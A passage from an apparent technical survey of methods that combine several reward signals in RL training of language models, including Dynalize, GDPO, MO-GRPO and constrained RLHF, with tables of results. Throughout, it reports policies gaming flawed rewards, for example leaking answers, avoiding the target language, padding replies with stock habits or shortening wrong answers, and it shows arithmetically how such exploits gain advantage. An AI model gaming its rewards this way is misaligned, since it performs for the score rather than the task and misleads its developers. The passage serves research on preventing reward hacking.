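$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. For $P_{\text{answer}}$, a pretrained network converts the reasoning section and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" into vectors. If the similarity between the section and its closest phrase exceeds a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

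The definition doesn't include a score for a correct answer in the wrong format, although this is the kind of response an exploit is meant to produce. If such a response still gets the full point, one with a leak penalty of 0.9 scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. That is less than a properly reasoned correct answer scores, but more than the zero given to a careful attempt that ends in a wrong answer.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same collection and 200 from the health section of another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The table compares training on the answer key with and without the penalties.

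| Model | Test questions | Hacking rate without penalties | Hacking rate with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same collection | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Same collection | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

Qwen's hacking rate fell sharply on both tests. Llama's fell on familiar questions but rose slightly on unfamiliar ones. With 200 questions per test, the changes in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance.

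The hacking rate comes from the same two detectors that issued the penalties, so it is not an independent measure. A lower rate means that the policy triggers the detectors less often, not necessarily that it reasons better. A response that fills the reasoning section with irrelevant clinical prose and then guesses the right letter would pass all three components.

Accuracy is measured by checking answers against a key. The training reward includes the same check, though the test questions were new. The only human judgement comes from a survey of 15 people with college degrees and no clinical expertise, who each compared ten pairs of responses. They preferred the Llama model trained with penalties 74 times and the original Llama 25 times, and chose "both" or "neither" the other 51 times. The paper's text gives a ratio of more than five to one, but these counts give about three to one. The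 original model had received none of the extra training, so the survey results don't show how much of the preference was due to the penalties rather than the rest of that training. Two language models also graded responses, but the paper reports only how well their scores agreed, and on reward hacking they didn't agree at all.

### A different judge for each kind of task

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance combined fixed checks with a learned judge to counter both reward hacking and falling response diversity. The fixed checks, called reasoning task verifiers, include sandboxes that run submitted code. The learned judge is a generative reward model, a language model that compares a response with a reference and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good.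 On reasoning tasks, the reference is the known correct answer. On other tasks, such as creative writing, a Bradley–Terry reward model selects the reference from several responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning.

Each task has only one type of judge, so an exploit has to get past only that one. The experiment therefore cannot show whether two signals on the same response would catch exploits that one misses, but it does show how long each signal stays useful. On tasks with verifiers, test scores rose throughout training. When the generative model had a known answer to judge against, they rose until about step 2,800. Without a known answer, they rose until about step 2,100 and then declined. The test scores were not part of the training reward, but the judges may not explain all of these differences because the tasks also differed. Creative writing, for example, may be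 harder to keep improving for other reasons.

The paper reports the same figure, 2,100 steps, for the Bradley–Terry model and for the generative model that uses references chosen by the Bradley–Terry model. This fits the concern about shared errors. If the Bradley–Terry model scores a flashy but poor response highest, the generative model then uses that response as its standard.

The generative model's errors became obvious when the researchers added five million new prompts to their original one million. Overall performance did not improve, and it declined after about step 3,500. Around 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy's responses were better than the references. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse, and that hacking became more frequent and severe as the score rose.

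They responded by keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, which they considered harder to exploit, and by training on code first, then adding mathematics and finally the other tasks. After these changes, the overall score on the harder of two test sets rose from 23.9 to 25.1 for a model with about 25 billion parameters and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one with about 150 billion. Human evaluators also rated the larger model higher than before, at 67.6 against 64.4, a statistically significant difference. These are outside judgements of quality, but the runs being compared differed in how prompts were selected and ordered. No run removed the verifiers or the generative model, so the gains are not evidence for the hybrid itself.

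Shen and colleagues measured diversity using entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many continuations, and found that it fell steadily during ordinary training. With the new data, entropy stayed above the baseline in creative writing and role-play but fell below it in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. They attribute the higher entropy in creative tasks to removing creative prompts whose responses differed only in broad, easily learned ways.

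The paper's analysis of similar responses gives better support for combining judges. When only a few edits would turn one response into another, the verifiers still gave the two clearly different scores. The generative model did too when it had a correct answer for comparison, but it hardly distinguished them without one. The judges therefore do have different blind spots, although this design never applies them to the same response.

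### Dynalize: penalties written during training

Fixed penalties cover only exploits that somebody has listed in advance, and open-ended tasks have no answer key to help catch the others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) address this with Dynalize, which looks for new exploits while the policy trains. The preference reward model still scores quality, and a language model subtracts points for specific bad habits.

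Every five steps, another language model, the proposer, examines 32 recent rollouts, two from each of 16 groups. It receives the current penalties, each rollout's reward-model score, and a label showing whether that score is above or below the group's average. The proposer looks for flaws in the high-scoring rollouts, because training already discourages the low-scoring ones. If it finds the same flaw in at least two groups, it writes a penalty with a title and a description that a judge can apply to a single response. A further pass rejects new penalties that overlap with existing ones, and each round adds at most one.

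Active penalties sit in a buffer. The judge, a smaller model, checks every rollout against the whole buffer in one pass. If no sampled rollout triggers a penalty in a given step, the buffer drops it, and the proposer can introduce it again later. All this runs alongside training, so the policy doesn't have to wait for an update. Each response loses half a point for every active penalty it triggers, so its reward is

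$$R = s - 0.5\,n$$

where $s$ is the reward-model score and $n$ the number of penalties triggered. A reply with a reward-model score of 1.6 and two penalties ends up with 0.6, below a plainer reply that scores 0.9. Their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty costs half a point in every group. An exploit that raises the reward-model score by more than that still pays.

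The researchers trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. In creative writing, it had learned from human preferences between stories. The external tests were MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100.

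| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Mean, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward-model score kept rising while the external results peaked and then declined. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores but better external results. The penalties reduced the decline but did not prevent it. After their peak, Dynalize's external results fell by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in creative writing, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 for the reward model alone.

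Neither benchmark was part of the training reward, but GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so it may have favoured responses without the habits it had singled out. As a check, two other language models rated the same counselling conversations. At the end of training, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points in their ratings, and by 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. Only GLM 5.2 judged the creative-writing benchmark.

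Much of Dynalize's gain in counselling is in style. Averaged over the last 50 steps, it led by 1.14 points on MindEval's criterion for natural, unformulaic language and by 0.19 on clinical accuracy. A developer could also avoid most of the decline by keeping the best checkpoint from reward-model-only training. Dynalize's average over the last 50 steps is 0.15 points higher than that checkpoint's score overall and 0.07 higher on clinical accuracy.

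The style problems were severe, though. Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize generated 20 penalties for counselling, including ones for asking several questions at once and for explaining a technique at needless length. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but common ones persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed active and the buffer tended to grow.

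At the end of training, more than 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of these habits, with an average of over four per reply. The average under Dynalize was below two. The judge that counted the habits had also applied the penalties during training, so this comparison, unlike the benchmark scores, measures success on the training reward.

The reward model could in principle learn from the same discoveries. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred response triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one, and added them to the reward model's original training set of about 30,000 samples. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on it, the reward rose while MindEval scores again peaked and fell, and most of the habits Dynalize then discovered were new. Training on whole conversations,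 with up to four replies to a simulated patient, did not prevent hacking either. In both settings, Dynalize did better than the reward model alone.

Dynalize can act only after an exploit has appeared in several rollouts, and a judge must read every response. The proposer also has to identify the behaviour as a flaw, so an error that both it and the reward model rate as good counselling would never enter the buffer. A policy may also learn to satisfy a penalty's wording without improving. The experiments cover one task at a time, so it is unclear how well the method would work in a run that mixes many tasks.

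### Signals learned from the same preferences

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) also turns observed preferences into explicit criteria, but it does so before training. It gives 256 pairs of responses to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons about why the preferred response in each pair was better, extracts rules from that reasoning, and merges the duplicates. During training, a small language model checks whether a response satisfies each rule. AutoRule multiplies the share of satisfied rules by 10, so that its weight is similar to that of the reward-model score, and adds the two.

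On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's and corrects for length, the AutoRule policy won 21.6% of comparisons, against 16.8% for the best baseline with the same reward model. On the second turn of MT-Bench conversations, it scored 7.83 out of 10, against 7.38. The judges in both tests were language models that were not part of the training reward. In a longer run, the win rate of ordinary GRPO declined after step 52 on prompts like those used in training, while AutoRule's stayed high. A GRPO run tuned to control length also avoided this decline, but its AlpacaEval win rate was about five percentage points below AutoRule's.

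Some of the gain may come from brevity, since the judge accepted a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. Without this condition and the rescaling, the AlpacaEval score fell to 14.5%. Another run scored 16.5%, but it lacked only the conciseness condition according to the paper's table and only the rescaling according to its text. The rules and the reward model also come from the same dataset, UltraFeedback. Language models produced most of the preferences in it, and a mistaken preference can affect both signals.

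Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a different combination in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper accepted at ICLR 2026. A multi-objective reward model predicts separate scores for attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. The researchers expected it to be harder to exploit than a single preference score, because a policy would have to do well on every attribute. But detailed ratings are scarcer than simple comparisons, so these models are often weak.

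Reinforcement learning on the combined scores of a separately trained preference model and multi-objective model produced better responses than two existing defences against reward hacking. But using the combined score to pick the best of many responses gave worse results than using the preference model alone, because the multi-objective model was weak. An extra signal that scores responses poorly can therefore do harm even when no model is exploiting it.

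The proposed solution is to train one network with two outputs, one for preferences and one for attributes. With 40,000 comparisons and a two-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the preference output's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response. During reinforcement learning, responses kept improving according to a separate seven-billion-parameter reward model. That model was not part of the training reward, but it is also a preference model and may share some of the same biases.

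The preference output alone worked about as well in these runs as the average of both outputs, so the benefit did not depend on a second vote during policy training. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the shared network, which learns finer distinctions from the attribute ratings. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high preference score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

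$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon$$

Here $r_s$ is the preference score, $r_m$ is the average attribute score, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the two kinds of rating tend to agree, and it is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Joint training improves the preference score by making the two outputs depend on the same features, which is a different mechanism from combining two judges with unrelated errors.

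## The view that the fault lies in how rewards are added up

Rewards that miss different errors can correct each other only if the policy learns from all of them. A third group of researchers argues that the usual method often prevents this. Developers add up the rewards for each rollout and GRPO computes the advantages from the total, but even a sound reward can lose its influence in that step.

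The best evidence for this view is an experiment with two simple rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics problems. Each response earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Training on the sum of the two rewards lowered the model's AIME score from 29.8% to 23.1%. When the researchers combined the same rewards differently, the model scored 29.4%, and fewer of its responses exceeded the limit.

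Adding up the rewards could cause such a loss in two ways. The reward with the larger variance can dominate the total, and different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantage.

### The reward with the larger variance dominates

GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts in a group, so a reward that hardly varies within the group has little effect on the total, however important it is. Suppose one translation scores 0.70 for accuracy and 0.40 for readability, and another scores 0.60 and 0.90. The second gets the higher total, 1.50 compared with 1.10, because readability scores happen to be more spread out than accuracy scores.

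Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed this fault in September 2025. They proved that in a very large group, the correlation between a reward $R_i$ and the advantage $A$ is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$ that of the total, and $X_i$ the sum of the reward's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 = 5.10. The first reward then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage and the second 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

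Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalizes each of the $K$ rewards within the group before adding them:

$$A^{\mathrm{MO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Multiplying a reward by ten now changes nothing, since its mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor. If the $K$ rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

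The researchers tested this on English-to-Chinese translation with Llama-3.2-3B. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and TRank, a measure of readability. With ordinary GRPO, the policy learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese. The share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% with GRPO, but fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the training reward, preferred the GRPO model to the original in 33.2% of comparisons and the MO-GRPO model to the original in 71.7%.

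However, a simple correction to the readability reward achieved nearly as much as MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for non-Chinese text cut GRPO's share of such outputs to 1.2% and raised its win rate to 71.5%, compared with 0.6% and 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Most of the damage therefore depended on a loophole in one reward, which the larger variance made more rewarding to exploit.

Normalizing within every group may not be necessary either. For English-to-Japanese translation, Ichihara and colleagues also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from older data, and kept those values fixed during training. This prevented reward hacking too, though MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing group by group. Fixed values require an extra pass over the data, and they can fit badly when the texts come from several domains.

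Equal influence can also stop a model from learning. In a test on general instructions, one reward came from a preference model that tends to give long answers higher scores, and the other gave higher scores to answers close to the length of a reference text. Training a Qwen model with MO-GRPO moved the preference score only from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but it doesn't help a developer who wanted better answers.

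Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar imbalance in training without an answer key. Their two rewards were the agreement between sampled answers and the policy's confidence in its own tokens. When they added the rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the update as the agreement reward. Normalizing them separately reduced the imbalance, but the policy still degenerated around step 240. To delay this, the researchers had to add a penalty on the 2% of tokens most likely to narrow the policy's choices. Even when balanced, both rewards reinforce answers the policy already favours.

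### Different combinations, the same advantage

The second fault arises even when all rewards have the same scale. A rollout that earns two rewards can be reinforced no more strongly than one that earns only one. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages.

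Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward before adding:

| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared distances by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would turn 0.71 into 1 and 1.41 into 2, without changing the pattern.

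For reward $k$, prompt $i$ and rollout $j$, GDPO first computes

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}{\mathrm{std}(r_k^{(i,1)}, \dots, r_k^{(i,G)})}$$

It then adds the results for all $n$ rewards, with a weight $w_k$ for each one:

$$S^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,A_k^{(i,j)}$$

Finally, it rescales these sums over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A^{(i,j)} = \frac{S^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

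With equal weights, the first two steps are the same as MO-GRPO. The third step keeps the updates from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it. It divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative influence of the rewards.

A simpler fix would be to drop the division by the standard deviation, as OLMo 3 does. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this when training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call external tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Over five runs, the policies trained without the division never produced the correct format on the test, compared with rates of 76.3% for GRPO and 80.7% for GDPO. This may be partly because the two rewards differ in scale. When all rollouts in a group are equally correct, the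 division enlarges a one-point difference in format to the scale of the differences in other groups. Without the division, it stays small compared with correctness differences of up to six points in those groups.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2026) extended the argument to decimal scores in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to describe images, with separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and language. They proved that if the other rollouts in a group stay the same, GRPO gives a rollout the same advantage for any combination of rewards with the same total. In their experiments, normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, worked better than adding the rewards first.

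A developer who adds two rewards with equal weights has chosen to value a point of each equally. GDPO can separate two responses with equal totals, but how it separates them depends on how much each reward varies within the group, not on the developer's preferences. Liu and colleagues count the distinct advantages each method produces and treat a higher count as a more precise signal, but a higher count doesn't mean the new distinctions are useful.

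One of Liu and colleagues' own examples also fails. In a group of three, the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. The totals are all 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here. It does for each reward separately, but the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the two sets of advantages are opposites and their equally weighted sum is zero.

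### What GDPO achieved

In the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. On AIME, they sampled 16 responses per problem, each up to 32,000 tokens long. The table gives the accuracy, with the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
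| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO had higher accuracy and fewer overlong responses than GRPO for every model. But no model improved on its original accuracy with GDPO, and Qwen3-4B fell from 63.7% to 56.9%. The original models solved many AIME problems with long responses, which the length reward discourages however the rewards are combined.

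The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gaps of two or three points for the larger models could be due to chance. Across five mathematics tests, the 7B model averaged 68.8% with GDPO and 68.3% with GRPO, compared with 68.0% before training.

The 1.5B model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps under both methods, while its correctness score fell. With GDPO, correctness recovered and kept improving. With GRPO, it recovered less, then declined after about 400 steps, and the longest responses began to grow again.

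GDPO's better control of length follows partly from its formula. Suppose half of a group's 16 answers are correct and all but one stay within the length limit. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length. Before the batch step, a correct answer scores 2.0 higher than a wrong one, and a response within the limit scores 4.1 higher than one that exceeds it. If the rewards are added first, the two differences are equal. GDPO thus penalizes a rare violation about twice as heavily as a wrong answer, although both rewards have a weight of 1.

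In a programming experiment, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO with two rewards but about equally accurate with three. When training rewarded passing tests and keeping correct solutions short, GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When training also rewarded code that ran without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rate, though GDPO produced fewer crashes and fewer overlong responses.

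### Weights and gates

A developer who cares more about correctness than length would normally lower the weight on length. For the 7B model, Liu and colleagues tried length weights from 1 down to 0.25. They also tried gating, which pays the length reward only if the answer is correct:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within the limit and correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

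The AIME results, again with the share of overlong responses in brackets, were:

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gating | GDPO with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

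Without gating, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. The rate rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight.

When every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, only the length reward distinguishes the rollouts, and its weight cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as HERO's $\alpha$ does in such groups. A length reward weighted 0.25 therefore pushes the policy towards short wrong answers as hard as one weighted 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, so a smaller weight weakens the push, but short wrong answers are still rewarded over long ones.

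Gating removes this incentive. Without it, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both earn 1. With it, the short wrong answer earns 0, the long correct answer 1, and a short correct answer 2. In a group with no correct answers, brevity earns nothing, so the policy can keep reasoning at length on problems it has not yet solved.

Gating raised accuracy at every weight under both methods. At a weight of 1, it raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's original 55.4%, but it also raised the share of responses that exceeded the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. At most weights, gating improved accuracy more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did. The choice of what to reward therefore mattered at least as much as how the rewards were normalized, though GDPO kept more responses within the limit.

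Liu and colleagues also report that changing the length reward's weight has a more predictable effect once that reward is gated. This holds for GRPO, where the share of overlong responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. But with GDPO, almost all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75.

For image descriptions, Ye and colleagues use a gate that gives the language reward only if the length is within a set range relative to the reference text. The range has an upper limit because a description can cover more of the reference by including everything, and a lower limit because it can avoid errors by leaving things out. They chose a gate over a penalty that grows with the difference in length because such a penalty could push the policy towards the reference length too early and restrict its exploration.

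### Testing the repair by arithmetic

Both GDPO and MO-GRPO give a reward more influence when it varies less. This helps if the reward is sound and the policy has been neglecting it, but does harm if the reward has a flaw that the policy has just begun to exploit. The following calculation comes from the formulas, not from an experiment.

Suppose 8 of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct. Two rollouts exploit a flaw in a second pass-or-fail reward, and one of them is also correct. The rewards are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.50 for correctness and 0.33 for the second reward. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.60.

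If GRPO adds the rewards first, earning either one raises a rollout's advantage by 1/0.60 = 1.67. If GDPO normalizes them separately, correctness is worth 1/0.50 = 2.00 and the exploit 1/0.33 = 3.02. The batch step divides both by 1.41 if all groups are alike, which leaves 1.41 for correctness and 2.14 for the exploit. The advantages are:

| Rollout | Number in group | Added first | Normalized separately |
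|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no exploit | 7 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Correct, with exploit | 1 | 2.29 | 2.58 |
| Wrong, with exploit | 1 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| Wrong, no exploit | 7 | −1.04 | −0.97 |

Adding the rewards before normalizing gives the wrong answer with the exploit the same advantage as an honest correct answer. Normalizing each reward separately is worse, because it gives the wrong answer more than twice the advantage of the honest one. Correctness has the larger variance in this group, so MO-GRPO removes a dominance that was favoring correct answers.

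The exploit gets the most extra weight when it is rare. If only one rollout in 16 had used it, the exploit would count about twice as much as correctness. The extra weight disappears once half the group uses the exploit, but by then the policy has learned it. The same effect helps on a hard problem with a single correct answer, because correctness is then the rare reward and gets more weight.

Gating the second reward on correctness stops the policy from gaining by exploiting the flaw in wrong answers. The advantage of a wrong answer with the exploit drops to −0.79, the same as for every other wrong answer. But only one rollout now earns the second reward, so its advantage rises to 3.07, compared with 0.47 for a correct answer without the exploit. The policy therefore learns even faster to exploit the flaw in correct answers.

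GRPO's division can also turn a trivial difference in a decimal score into a large advantage. Adding the rewards before normalizing can prevent this, but normalizing them separately brings the problem back. Suppose one of four answers is correct, and one wrong answer has a style score of 0.51 while the other three answers have 0.50. If the rewards are added first, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong answer with the 0.51 style score gets −0.56. If they are normalized separately, both answers get 1.15 before the batch step.

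Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when some rewards are more reliable or more important than others. They suggest setting weights by confidence or priority, but leave the method to future work. HERO avoids the problem by using the preference score only to rank responses that received the same verdict.

### Stopping each reward at a threshold

Researchers had looked for alternatives to a fixed weighted sum before GRPO became the standard method. In October 2023, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues proposed raising each reward during training only as far as it remains a useful guide, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

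A reward's *proxy point* is the value beyond which further increases start to lower true quality. A weighted sum keeps rewarding increases past that point. The best weights also depend on how long training lasts, because a reward that helps early may mislead the policy later.

Their method turns the proxy points into thresholds $\theta_i$ and learns the weights during training:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \ge 0}\ \ v_0^\pi + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu_i\,(v_i^\pi - \theta_i)$$

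Here $v_i^\pi$ is the expected value of reward $i$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\mu_i$ is its weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. While a reward is below its threshold, its weight rises, and training puts more emphasis on increasing that reward. Once the reward passes the threshold, the weight falls towards zero. The main objective $v_0^\pi$ is to stay close to the original model, measured by the negative of the KL divergence. The policy therefore departs from the original only as far as needed to meet the thresholds.

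In this version, called μ-PPO, a reward can still rise past its threshold as a side effect of other changes. A second version, ξ-PPO, requires each reward to equal its threshold. The weights on its rewards can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down when it exceeds its threshold.

The experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line matched a reference line in wording, and the other measured how well it matched in intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety as a substitute for human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

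Both μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached higher outside scores than ordinary PPO, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. PPO used the best fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number of runs that the researchers had used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Capping each reward while keeping the usual weighted sum did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

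The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the outside score rise faster at first, but the score levelled off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% led the policy to optimize the rewards past the point where they were useful. Thresholds chosen for the two rewards together worked better than those found by training on each reward separately, because the rewards are correlated.

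Finding these thresholds requires repeated measurements of true quality, which developers usually lack. The researchers reduced the computation needed with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, but it still needs those measurements. They tested only two rewards, and they warn that the search may have been easy because the range of workable thresholds was small.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model. The researchers found that the weights adjusted too slowly under the function Moskovitz and colleagues used to keep them between −1 and 1, so a weight stayed high long after the reward had met its threshold. They replaced that function with a cut-off at the two limits.

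Another weakness was theoretical, in that the standard guarantee for this kind of training covers the average of all policies along the way, not the final policy that a developer would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) claims that the final policy converges under its method. However, the method's thresholds are minimum scores for secondary goals, which prevent the policy from neglecting a goal but don't on their own stop it from exploiting the reward for that goal.

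### Making a sum mean "all of these"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, kept the sum but changed the scores that enter it. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and replace its score $r$ with the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of that preference:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$$

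where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's score. Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost point for point with $r$. Above it, $u$ levels off and can never exceed zero.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies it by 1.01. With transformed scores, the policy therefore gains little from improving a response that is already good, or from finding features that push its score beyond the range where the reward model is reliable.

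The transformation also changes the meaning of a sum. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards represents the probability that a response is good in every respect. Suppose one response beats the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw sums are equal because the second response's very high harmlessness score offsets its weak helpfulness. After the transformation, the first has a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

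This limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting one reward. Even a perfect harmlessness score could raise the second response's joint probability only to 0.45. The method resembles gating, except that a failure on one reward reduces the total without a fixed cut-off.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if, for a given response, the judgements on the different properties are independent. When two reward models share a flaw, such as a bias toward a confident tone, the product counts the same mistake twice, as if the two scores were separate evidence.

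Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores, using a separate, larger reward model to judge whether responses were both more helpful and more harmless than before reinforcement learning. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the original model, especially at large distances, where the raw sum had led to reward hacking. In tests on single rewards, the transformation also reduced the use of bulleted lists and of stock advice to consult a professional. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may share some of their biases, but evaluation with a second language model gave similar results in the single-reward tests.

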